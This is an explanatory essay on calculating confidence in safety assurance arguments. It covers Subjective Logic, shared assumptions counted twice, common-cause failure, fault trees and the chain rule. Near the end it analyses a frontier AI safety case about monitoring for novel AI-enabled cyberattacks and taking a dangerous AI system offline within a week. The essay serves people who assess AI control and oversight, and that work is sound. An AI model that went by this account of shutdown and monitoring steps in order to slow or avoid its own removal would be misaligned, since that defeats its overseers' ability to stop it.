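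- belief, b, the weight in favour of the claim
- disbelief, d, the weight against it
- uncertainty, u, the weight that the evidence has not assigned to either side
- the base rate, a, the probability that the claim would have without any evidence.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. The formula P = b + a × u converts an opinion into a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty u, set by the base rate a, to the belief b. An opinion with no uncertainty is an ordinary probability. A vacuous opinion, written (0, 0, 1), is all uncertainty and represents having no evidence.

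Assessors can build opinions from counts. With r observations in favour and s against, the formulas are

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight that determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. Two observations in favour and one against give an opinion of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). With a base rate of 0.9, the probability is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.76. The base rate has a large effect because there are only three observations. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability would be 0.60.

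*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses counts from a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The component found 2,334 cones in the test data and missed 106. For these counts, the subjective logic formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. With a base rate of one half, the resulting probability is about 0.956. This matches Laplace's rule of succession, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), where r is the number of cones found and s is the number missed.

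The tiny uncertainty reflects only the number of cones, not whether the test data resemble real roadworks. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add uncertainty by hand, for reasons such as limited knowledge of the dataset's quality. The amount they add is a judgement, just as P(A) is.

Counts like these also make it easy to confuse a rate with confidence in a claim about that rate. The figure of 0.956 estimates the share of cones that the component finds. Given these results, a claim that it finds at least 90% of cones like those in the test would almost certainly be true, while a claim that it finds at least 99% would almost certainly be false. The opinion built from the counts is the same in both cases, so an assessor has to compare the rate with the requirement before she treats it as belief in the claim.

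### Averaging over an assumption with opinions

In Subjective Logic, conditional deduction corresponds to the law of total probability. It produces an unconditional opinion about the claim from an opinion about the assumption, an opinion about the claim if the assumption holds, and an opinion about the claim if the assumption fails. *Belief Calculus*, an earlier paper by Jøsang, states the general principle that replacing each opinion in such an expression with its single probability gives the ordinary probability formula.

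At the level crossing, the assessor can now enter a vacuous opinion for G1 if A fails, instead of inventing a number. Her opinion about A is (0.9, 0.1, 0), and her opinion about G1 if A holds is (0.95, 0.05, 0). Because her opinion about A contains no uncertainty, each part of the answer is a simple weighted average:

- belief is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.855
- disbelief is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.045
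- uncertainty is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.10.

The three possible values for the missing term correspond to three choices of base rate. A base rate of zero turns this opinion into a probability of 0.855, one half gives 0.905, and one gives 0.955. By reporting the opinion, the assessor can postpone the choice and show readers how much the probability depends on it, but she still has to choose a base rate if the railway wants a single number.

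Herd and colleagues use conditional deduction throughout their method. They write the treatment of an assumption as their equation 5:

ω_G = ω_A ⊚ (ω_G|A, ω_G|¬A).

Here ω (omega) stands for an opinion, ¬A means "not A", and the circled symbol is conditional deduction. The conditional claim "G, given A" stays in the diagram with its own opinion. The calculation combines that opinion with the other two to give an unconditional opinion about G. The assessor marks A as consumed at G.

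The equation makes the missing term explicit because it requires an opinion for "G, given not A". Where data on that case are sparse, Herd and colleagues recommend an opinion with high disbelief and a written record of the choice. In practice, this brings the term back close to zero. They apply the same operation to every arrow from a claim to its support, so each arrow needs its own pair of conditional opinions. They acknowledge that eliciting so many opinions is a practical challenge.

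Their worked example has a top goal, G1 (not the G1 at the level crossing), which needs two lower goals to be true and has one assumption, A1, attached. Three items of evidence support the argument. For each supporting arrow, the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and total disbelief if it is false. In the most realistic of their three scenarios, the opinions about the evidence are (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

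The first item of evidence gives the goal directly above it a belief of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Continuing this way to the top gives (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) for "G1, given A1", which corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 with a base rate of one half.

The next step is to consume A1, but their table of results gives the same opinion, (0.74, 0.05, 0.21), for the unconditional G1. The conditional and unconditional opinions are also identical in the other two scenarios. Equation 5 gives this result if the assessor believes A1 completely, because averaging over A1 then changes nothing. The table therefore contains no example of an assumption lowering confidence.

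A separate graph varies the opinion about A1. It has one curve for full belief, one for a partial belief of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and one labelled "full uncertainty". The last curve uses the opinion (0, 1, 0), which the paper itself describes as total disbelief. Full uncertainty would be the vacuous opinion, (0, 0, 1).

Disbelief in A1 lowers confidence in G1 much more than ignorance about A1 does. Suppose G1 gets total disbelief if A1 fails, as their conclusions do when a supporting premise fails. An assessor who is sure that A1 is false then gives G1 a probability of zero. An assessor who knows nothing about A1 and uses a base rate of one half gives G1 a probability of about 0.42. For the partial belief, the probability would be about 0.55.

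These faults are in the illustration, and equation 5 is sound. But the example also doesn't test the rule against reapplying a consumed assumption, because its only assumption is at the top.

### A small doubt about a very strong claim

When the claim is about a rare failure, the missing term can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Bishop and colleagues examined an example of reasoning they had met in real safety cases. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. To be safe, he claims only that it fails less than once in 1,000, and treats this weaker claim as certain. Discussions about Sizewell B seemed at one stage to use similar reasoning.

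Let y be the failure probability in the strong claim and x the expert's doubt about that claim. He has told nobody anything else about his beliefs, so a cautious assessor has to imagine the worst beliefs that fit. If the strong claim is true, the failure probability is as high as the claim allows, which is y. If it is false, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

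(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the law of total probability with the missing conditional probability set to one. One is the cautious choice because the event is now a failure, just as zero was the cautious choice for the claim that the detector works.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the bound is 0.0100099, or about 1 in 100. That is ten times worse than the weaker claim the expert wanted to treat as certain. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so making the strong claim stronger would not help. Even if he were 99% confident that the system never fails, the bound would still be 1 in 100.

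To justify treating the failure probability as 1 in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the claim were instead that it is below 1 in 100,000, the expert would still need about 99.90% confidence. Few experts could defend that much confidence from judgement alone.

Bishop and colleagues found this bound disappointing and looked for evidence that would improve it. The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, and a single successful demand rules that out. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The bound is 0.010495 before any operation and drops to 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure.

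It can never drop below 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the expert has not said how his belief is spread below that value. It can go lower if he assigns even a small probability to the software having no faults. The improvement also depends on the assumptions that the demands represent real use and that the oracle recognises every failure. Doubt about either assumption introduces another term that the calculation leaves out.

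The bound also applies to one demand only, and Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying it out to estimate the chance of surviving many. Suppose the same expert, with x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, wants to know the chance of 100 demands without a failure. Treating each demand as a separate 1-in-100 risk gives about 37%. Under the worst beliefs that fit what he said, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99999^100, or about 99%. The first figure is too low because it counts his doubt 100 times, once for each demand, when that doubt is about whether his one system is bad.

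### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

The assumption in the formula can also be that a whole argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used it in this way for catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, gives only the chance on the condition that its own reasoning is correct. The full probability is

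P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

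Setting the missing term to zero leaves the estimate at about one in a billion, while setting it to one raises the estimate to one in 1,000. Neither extreme is much use here, whereas for G1 the same two choices changed the answer only from 0.855 to 0.955. A decision about such a rare disaster therefore depends almost entirely on the missing term, which the report does not give.

As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These are loose comparisons for a physics report that many specialists have checked, but they make a flaw rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

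One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The analysis did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out and corrected it after the collider had been running for five years. Their revised estimate of the risk was still very low, below one in a trillion per year.

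Ord and colleagues mainly consider the fear that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever from such black holes". They gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^−40. If that is the probability of disaster when the argument is sound, the first term in the formula is effectively zero, and all the remaining risk is in the second.

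Ord and colleagues then asked how small the second term would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster has to be below 1,000 in 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought few people would claim to know this number, and that putting it so low without a further argument would be too bold. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

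This shows that the report was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that the collider was dangerous. The two unknown figures, P(flawed) and P(disaster | flawed), depend on what counts as a flaw. If every slip in a calculation counts, flaws are common, but disaster given a flaw is very unlikely because most slips leave the conclusion intact. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion makes flaws much rarer and disaster given a flaw more likely. Retraction rates and dosing errors mostly fit the broader definition. Someone who takes P(flawed) from those records, but imagines an error that overturns the conclusion when choosing P(disaster | flawed), will get a product that is too high.

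Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. They reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

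They respond to the objection that some chance of a flaw will always remain by saying that a second, independent argument can reduce that chance. Giddings and Mangano in effect did this with three arguments. The first was that several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If that were wrong, black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and natural ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown any danger. If that failed too, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

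A second argument helps less if it could fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If a single misunderstanding about gravity would undermine both, the chance that both are flawed could be as high as one in 1,000.

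## What happens when one assumption is applied more than once

Repeating a statement doesn't change the probability that it is true. Suppose assumption A is that the test data are representative, and its probability, P(A), is 0.9. "A and A" is true in exactly the cases where A is true, so its probability is also 0.9. An assessor who multiplies by P(A) each time A appears would get 0.81 after two appearances, because this treats each appearance as a separate assumption that could fail while the others held.

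The mistake takes two forms. Someone may deduct the doubt about A from a confidence figure that already includes it. Or two assessors may each correctly average over A for their own claims, and someone else may then combine the results as if the claims were independent.

### Deducting the same doubt again

Averaging over A reduces confidence in G1 from 0.95 to 0.855. If a colleague working higher up the diagram mistakes 0.855 for a conditional figure and multiplies by 0.9 again, the result is 0.7695. In 1,000 projects, that would mean about 770 adequate detectors, although the assessor's beliefs imply 855. Herd and colleagues call this double discounting. Multiplying by 0.9 five times in total gives 0.95 × 0.9^5, or about 0.56.

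These figures use zero for confidence in G1 if A fails. More generally, write a for P(A), p for confidence in the claim if A holds and q for confidence if A fails. One averaging gives ap + (1 − a)q, which is the same as q + a(p − q). Someone who mistakes this result for p and averages again gets q + a²(p − q), and after k applications the figure is

q + a^k × (p − q).

As k grows, a^k shrinks towards zero and the figure approaches q. After enough repetitions, an assessor who is 90% sure of A therefore ends up close to the confidence she would have if she were certain that A was false. With the engineers' earlier estimate of 0.58 for q, one application gives 0.913 and five give about 0.80.

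Repetition can also make confidence too high. Suppose the engineers assume that every obstacle is dark and wet, and are 80% confident in the detector if the assumption is true and 98% confident if it is false. If the assumption has an even chance of being true, averaging over it once gives the correct confidence, 89%. Averaging again, with 89% in place of 80%, gives 93.5%.

### Combining two claims that share an assumption

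The top goal at the level crossing needs both G1 and G2. Out of 1,000 projects, A holds in 900, and both claims are true in 0.95 × 0.95 of those, or about 812, so the correct confidence that both are true is 0.812. An engineer who receives 0.855 for each claim and multiplies the two figures gets 0.731, because each figure already includes the 0.9 probability that A holds.

The rule against reapplying a consumed assumption does not prevent this. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their "and" and "or" operators assume independence and leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

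Suppose the railway installs two detectors, a camera and a radar, and needs only one of them to be adequate. Both went through the same test campaign, and each has the same confidence figures as G1. If A holds, the chance that both are inadequate is 0.05 × 0.05, so at least one is adequate with probability 0.9975. If A fails, the assessor has no confidence in either. The correct overall confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.9975, or about 0.898. Treating the two claims as independent gives 1 − 0.145 × 0.145, or about 0.979.

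| What the top goal needs | Correct confidence | Confidence if treated as independent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.812 | 0.731 | 0.081 too low |
| Either claim | 0.898 | 0.979 | 0.081 too high |

The two errors are the same size, but one matters more than the other. With two detectors, the railway reports a doubt of 2.1% when the correct figure is about 10.2%, which is almost five times as high.

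The errors match for any values of a, p and q. If the goal needs both claims, the correct confidence is ap² + (1 − a)q², and multiplying the two averages gives (ap + (1 − a)q)². Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

a(1 − a)p² + a(1 − a)q² − 2a(1 − a)pq = a(1 − a)(p − q)².

A square cannot be negative, so multiplying P(G1) by P(G2) never overstates the probability that both claims are true here. The probability that at least one claim is true is P(G1) + P(G2) minus the probability that both are, so if multiplying understates the probability of both, it overstates the probability of at least one by the same amount. With the level-crossing figures, this error is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95², or about 0.081.

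The factor a(1 − a) is zero when A is known to be true or false, and is largest, at 0.25, when A is equally likely to be either. The factor (p − q)² measures how much the claims depend on A. Assessors set q to zero out of caution, which makes this factor as large as it can be for a given p. In the two-detector case, that choice increases an error that makes the system look safer than it is.

If q is 0.58 instead, the formula gives an error of 0.012. But the formula assumes that the claims share only A, and 0.58 was an average over two cases, a low camera and heavy snow. If G2 has the same confidence as G1 in each case, both claims will probably hold with a low camera and fail in heavy snow. The claims are then still dependent after A has failed, and the error from multiplying is about 0.028, more than twice what the formula gives.

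In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA review of twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway (2016) suggest trying any new method on extreme cases first. One such case for shared assumptions is a pair of claims that are each true exactly when assumption A is true. If confidence in A is 0.9, confidence that both claims are true should also be 0.9, and so should confidence that at least one is true, because each of these statements is equivalent to A. A method that treats the claims as independent gives 0.81 for both and 0.99 for at least one.

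### When the error changes direction

An assumption can help one claim and harm another. Let p₁ and q₁ be the two confidences for G1, and p₂ and q₂ those for G2. The same subtraction then gives

a(1 − a)(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂).

If A makes one claim more likely and the other less likely, this product is negative. Multiplying the averages then gives too much confidence that both claims are true and too little that at least one is.

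Multiplying the confidence in two claims can overstate the confidence that both hold when a shared factor makes one claim more likely and the other less likely. The detector's sensitivity setting is such a factor. Suppose the railway is as likely to choose low sensitivity as high. At low sensitivity, the assessor is 50% confident that the detector misses few enough obstacles and 95% confident that it raises few enough false alarms. At high sensitivity, these figures are reversed. Confidence in each claim, averaged over the two settings, is 0.725, and multiplying the averages gives 0.526. But the probability that both claims hold is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, at either setting.

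Arguments that mix "and" with "or" are harder to judge without calculating. Suppose either of two routes can meet a goal, and every claim on both routes has the level-crossing figures and rests on A. If each route needs two claims, treating all the claims as independent overestimates confidence in the goal, giving 0.928 when the correct figure is 0.891. If each route needs three, it underestimates confidence, giving 0.859 when the correct figure is 0.882.

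Underestimating confidence can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a rival supplier's argument rests on two independent claims, each with confidence 0.87, which gives its top goal a confidence of 0.757. The railway should prefer the original detector, at 0.812, but will choose the rival if an engineer has reported the original's confidence as 0.731. Splitting an argument into more claims that rest on the same assumption also lowers the calculated confidence for no good reason.

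The direction of the error is in dispute for one published AI example. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This needs three things to be true:

- monitoring detects any novel cyberattack within one day
- staff revise the safety case within five days of detection
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

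The confidence figures are 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the same budget, team and research insights may support all three activities. If each estimate includes doubt about the budget, multiplying them counts that doubt three times, and the 22% result is too low.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact, because the wording already makes each later claim depend on the earlier ones. The product is exact only if the assessors estimated their confidence in revision assuming that the detection claim is true. The wording encourages them to estimate instead whether staff would act in time after an attack had been detected. A single detection is weak evidence about the budget, whereas learning that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day would suggest a well-funded team, and so make prompt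 revision more likely.

### The limit that a shared assumption sets

Even if one good detector is enough, adding more cannot make the doubt negligible when every claim rests on A and has no support without it. With n such claims, the correct confidence that at least one is true is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05^n), which never reaches 0.9. Treating the claims as independent gives 1 − 0.145^n, which approaches 1.

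| Claims resting on A | Any one is enough: correct | Any one is enough: as if independent | All are needed: correct | All are needed: as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8550 | 0.8550 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.8978 | 0.9790 | 0.812 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.8999 | 0.9970 | 0.772 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.9000 | 0.9999 | 0.696 | 0.457 |

With five detectors, the mistaken calculation gives a doubt of about 1 in 16,000. The correct doubt is 1 in 10, and the third, fourth and fifth detectors barely reduce it.

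Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts at once. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below that of the common cause. According to Jones, common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little.

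Suppose each unit fails with probability 0.1, and a tenth of that, 0.01, comes from a cause that disables every unit. The probability that all units fail together is then about 0.018 for two units, 0.011 for three and 0.010 for four. If the failures were independent, the probability for four units would be only 0.0001. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports, based on experience with commercial reactors, that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

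Jones recommends using units with different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared power, control or location. The equivalent in an argument is a claim that doesn't need A. Suppose the railway also runs a short trial at the crossing itself, which doesn't use the recordings and gives only 60% confidence in a third detector. The doubt left by the camera and radar, 0.102, falls to 0.102 × 0.4, or about 0.041, so total confidence rises to 0.959. Further claims resting on A could not raise it that far, however many were added.

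The limit of 0.9 depends on setting q to zero. If each detector had an even chance of being adequate after A failed, and these chances were independent, five detectors would leave a doubt of only about 0.003. But independence is hard to defend once A has failed, because heavy snow at the crossing could make the recordings unrepresentative and also blind every detector that relies on a clear view.

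### Repeated events in fault trees

Engineers use the same arithmetic in fault trees, which date from a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. A fault tree shows how basic events, such as a broken part, combine to make a whole system fail. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Because a fault tree tracks failure rather than success, an "and" in an assurance argument corresponds to an "or" in the fault tree. For example, if a goal needs both of two claims, the failure of either one defeats it.

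*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives the example of a small aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank. The aircraft fails if both engines fail, and an engine fails if its rotor fails or the fuel tank is empty. Each rotor fails with probability 0.4, and the tank is empty with probability 0.3.

Each engine therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. Multiplying the two engines' failure probabilities gives 0.336 for the aircraft, but this treats the shared fuel tank as two independent tanks. The correct figure is 0.412, which is 0.3 for an empty tank plus 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 for both engines failing with fuel in the tank. The difference of 0.076 is again a(1 − a)(p − q)², where a is the 0.7 probability of having fuel, p is the 0.6 probability that an engine runs with fuel, and q is the probability that it runs without fuel,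 which is zero.

The usual gate-by-gate calculation is fast but reliable only if no event feeds into more than one gate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg solves this by keeping a shared event as a symbol, L, until the branches that use it have joined, and applying the rule L² = L, since "A and A" is logically equivalent to A.

In the level crossing example, L is the probability of A. G1 and G2 each have confidence 0.95L, and their product is 0.9025L². The rule reduces this to 0.9025L, which is 0.812 when L is 0.9. If either claim is enough, the expression is 0.95L + 0.95L − 0.9025L², which reduces to 0.9975L, or 0.898. The rule can no longer be applied if 0.9 is substituted for L before multiplying.

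Another approach is to simplify the logic before doing any arithmetic. Engineers list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that make the system fail. For the aircraft, taking one cause of failure from each engine gives four combinations:

- right rotor and left rotor
- right rotor and no fuel
- no fuel and left rotor
- no fuel and no fuel.

The last combination is "no fuel", which is enough by itself to cause failure, so the two combinations of a rotor with no fuel are redundant. That leaves "no fuel", with probability 0.3, and "both rotors", with probability 0.16. The correct probability of failure is therefore 1 − 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.412.

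An event can still appear more than once after simplification, because different minimal cut sets can contain it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that software often combines cut sets as if they were independent, using a formula that Esary and Proschan proved to be an upper bound on the failure probability. The gap between this bound and the exact probability comes from events that the cut sets share.

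Suppose an accident at the crossing needs a stranded car and either a failed detector or a failed warning signal. A car is stranded with probability 0.1, and the detector and signal each fail with probability 0.5. The cut sets are "car and detector" and "car and signal", each with probability 0.05. Combining them as if they were independent gives 0.0975. Jahanian recommends taking out any event that appears in every cut set and multiplying by its probability once at the end. This gives 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075, which is exact here.

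The exact calculation can become impractical for a large tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. His method stays fast when few events are shared.

### Bounds that need only the number of uses

An engineer who cannot calculate an exact probability may still be able to bound it. Gatterbauer and Suciu studied this problem for databases whose records are only probably true in *Oblivious Bounds on the Probability of Boolean Functions* (2014). They replace each use of a repeated variable with an independent copy, and ask what probabilities the copies should have so that the result is guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

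Suppose an assumption with probability a appears as n copies in an argument. If the goal needs every claim, giving each copy probability a never makes the result too high, and giving each copy the nth root of a never makes it too low. If any one claim is enough, giving each copy probability a never makes the result too low, and giving each copy 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n) never makes it too high.

The table applies this to two claims with a = 0.9 and p = 0.95.

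| What the goal needs | Probability used for A at each claim | Result if q = 0 | Result if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.9, the original value | 0.731 | 0.819 |
| Both claims | Correct answer | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Both claims | 0.949, the square root | 0.812 | 0.859 |
| Either claim | 0.684, from the formula for "or" | 0.877 | 0.963 |
| Either claim | Correct answer | 0.898 | 0.973 |
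| Either claim | 0.9, the original value | 0.979 | 0.991 |

For "both", the square root of 0.9 gives the exact answer when q is zero, because each claim then contains A as a plain factor and multiplying the two square roots gives a single 0.9. When q is above zero, the square root gives too high a figure, so the original value is the cautious choice. For "either", the square root is the cautious choice and the original value is optimistic.

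Gatterbauer and Suciu prove that these are the best bounds one can get by choosing the copies' probabilities without looking at the rest of the expression. The bounds also hold when the other variables are correlated with one another, as long as the calculation handles those correlations correctly. But they hold only if A never makes any of the claims less likely, so they do not cover the sensitivity setting.

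The square root is also awkward to use in a real argument. Nobody believes that A has probability 0.949, and a manager who sees the resulting 0.901 beside G1 will think the assessor is surer of that claim than she is. If an author adds a third claim that rests on A, everyone has to switch to the cube root. And if someone uses the adjusted figures in a goal that needs only one of the two claims to hold, the result is 0.990, which is further from the correct 0.898 than the unadjusted 0.979.

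Gatterbauer and Suciu also discuss a method by Choi and Darwiche, which leaves the probability of the first copy of A unchanged and gives the second copy the probability of A given that the first claim is true. When q is zero, G1 cannot be true without A, so the second copy gets a probability of 1. Confidence in both claims is then 0.855 × 0.95, or 0.812. The method is exact if the claims share only one variable, but if they share several, the answer may be too high or too low.

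### A side-claim that recurs

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in each reasoning step by confidence in its side-claim. They do not discuss how to handle a side-claim that applies to several steps, as "the simulator is faithful to the real system" easily could. If four steps in a row rely on this side-claim and the assessor is 90% confident in it, their formula multiplies by 0.9 four times. This reduces confidence by 34%, although a single doubt justifies a reduction of only 10%.

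The result also depends on where the author writes the side-claim, even when the beliefs and the evidence are the same. In the camera and radar example, if the author attaches A as a side-claim once, to the step that combines the two detectors, the formula gives 0.9975 × 0.9, which is the correct 0.898. If the author attaches A separately to the step beneath each detector, the formula gives 0.979.

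Their full formula, which uses the conditional factor, avoids the mistake. If the supporting claim's 0.855 already includes doubt about A, its confidence given A is 0.95, and 0.95 × 0.9 gives 0.855. Their usual shortcut uses the unconditional figure instead, so it counts the doubt about A twice and gives 0.855 × 0.9 = 0.7695. An assessor can tell that the shortcut is unsafe here only if she knows what the 0.855 already includes.

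Their method for a goal divided into separate parts, such as different hazards, is less likely to count an assumption twice. It takes a weighted average of the confidence in each part, so it never multiplies the confidence in A by itself. Two parts at 0.855 average to 0.855, however much they share. Doubt about A is counted twice only if someone then applies A again as a side-claim to the whole goal.

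For more complicated dependencies, they recommend using software to calculate the probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which uncertain things influence which others. The assurance diagram does not contain the information needed to build such a network, so a person has to work out the dependencies. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), likewise allows assessors to multiply confidence in subclaims only if the subclaims are independent.

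One of Bloomfield and Rushby's networks shows how much a small shared doubt can matter. In it, the specification is correct with probability 0.99. If it is correct, the software built from it is correct with probability 0.99 and the test oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, those probabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.02. Bloomfield and Rushby say the numbers are "plucked from the air", but it is realistic for both probabilities to fall together, because programmers and testers often work from the same document.

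The probability of being correct, averaged over the specification, is 0.985 for the software and 0.941 for the oracle. Treating the two as independent and multiplying gives a probability of 0.927 that both are correct, close to the true value of 0.931. The dangerous case is when both are faulty, because the oracle may not detect the software's faults. Assuming independence puts the probability of this case at about 0.0009, but the true value is about 0.0054, six times as high. The absolute error is 0.0045 in both calculations.

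Bloomfield and Rushby give lower bounds on confidence that hold whatever the claims share, so they can be used when nobody can build the network. Confidence in both claims is at least one minus the sum of the doubts, which is 0.71 at the level crossing. Confidence in at least one claim is no lower than confidence in the stronger claim, which is 0.855 for the camera and the radar. A railway that doesn't know how the two claims are related therefore can't claim any extra confidence from the second detector.

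## Chains of claims whose numbers may already include the earlier doubt

An assessor who can put her claims in order doesn't always need a network or a bound. She can estimate the first claim, then the second on the supposition that the first is true, then the third on the supposition that both are true, and multiply. For claims C1, C2 and C3, the formula is

P(C1 and C2 and C3) = P(C1) × P(C2|C1) × P(C3|C1 and C2).

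This is the chain rule, and it is exact however strongly the claims depend on each other. Suppose C1 holds in 900 of 1,000 projects, C2 holds in 89% of those 900, and C3 holds in 95% of the 801 that remain. All three claims hold in about 761 projects. Each percentage has to refer to the projects still left, because the earlier steps have removed the others.

These figures come from an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, who also give unconditional confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the three claims. Multiplying those gives only 0.612. The unconditional figures for C2 and C3 are lower than the conditional ones because they include projects in which an earlier claim failed. The two sets of figures imply that C2 holds in only 49% of the projects where C1 fails, and C3 in about 20% of those where C1 or C2 fails. The 0.85 and 0.80 therefore already include some of the doubt about C1, and multiplying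 deducts it again.

A number beside a claim can also mean the probability that this claim and all the earlier ones hold, which gives a third result.

| What each number means | C1 | C2 | C3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This claim holds, supposing the earlier ones do | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.761 |
| This claim holds | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.612 |
| This claim and all the earlier ones hold | 0.90 | 0.801 | 0.761 | 0.549 |

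Only the product in the top row is correct. In the bottom row, the number for C3 is already the answer, so multiplying it by anything would be wrong.

An assessor who has only the unconditional figures can still find a minimum confidence by adding the doubts. The doubts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 add up to 0.45, so confidence in all three claims is at least 0.55. The 0.549 in the bottom row is below that minimum, so it is inconsistent with the assessor's beliefs.

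### Taking an AI system offline within a week

The three claims about detection, revision and removal in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* form such a chain. They support the parent claim that the developer can take the AI system offline within a week of a new type of attack. All four claims belong to an expanded version of Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing that an AI system could not do serious harm through cyberattacks.

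The researchers assumed some illustrative values for the support that the evidence gives each of these claims and for the side-claim attached to that evidence. Nobody elicited the confidence figures for the claims.

| Claim | Support from the evidence | Side-claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. Its assumed value of 0.8 lowers the product from 21.8% to about 17%.

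The researchers tested an elicitation method, but on different questions. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each instance gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The panel estimated how likely each of eight objections to the safety case was to stand. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% to the one that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The researchers used none of these estimates to calculate the 48%, 81% and 56%.

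The sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero, because the doubts of 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44 add up to more than one. The zero means that the three figures alone cannot rule out that at least one step always fails, not that the parent claim is false. The highest confidence they allow is 0.48, the figure for the weakest claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence among the assumptions behind the sum-of-doubts bound, but the bound does not need it.

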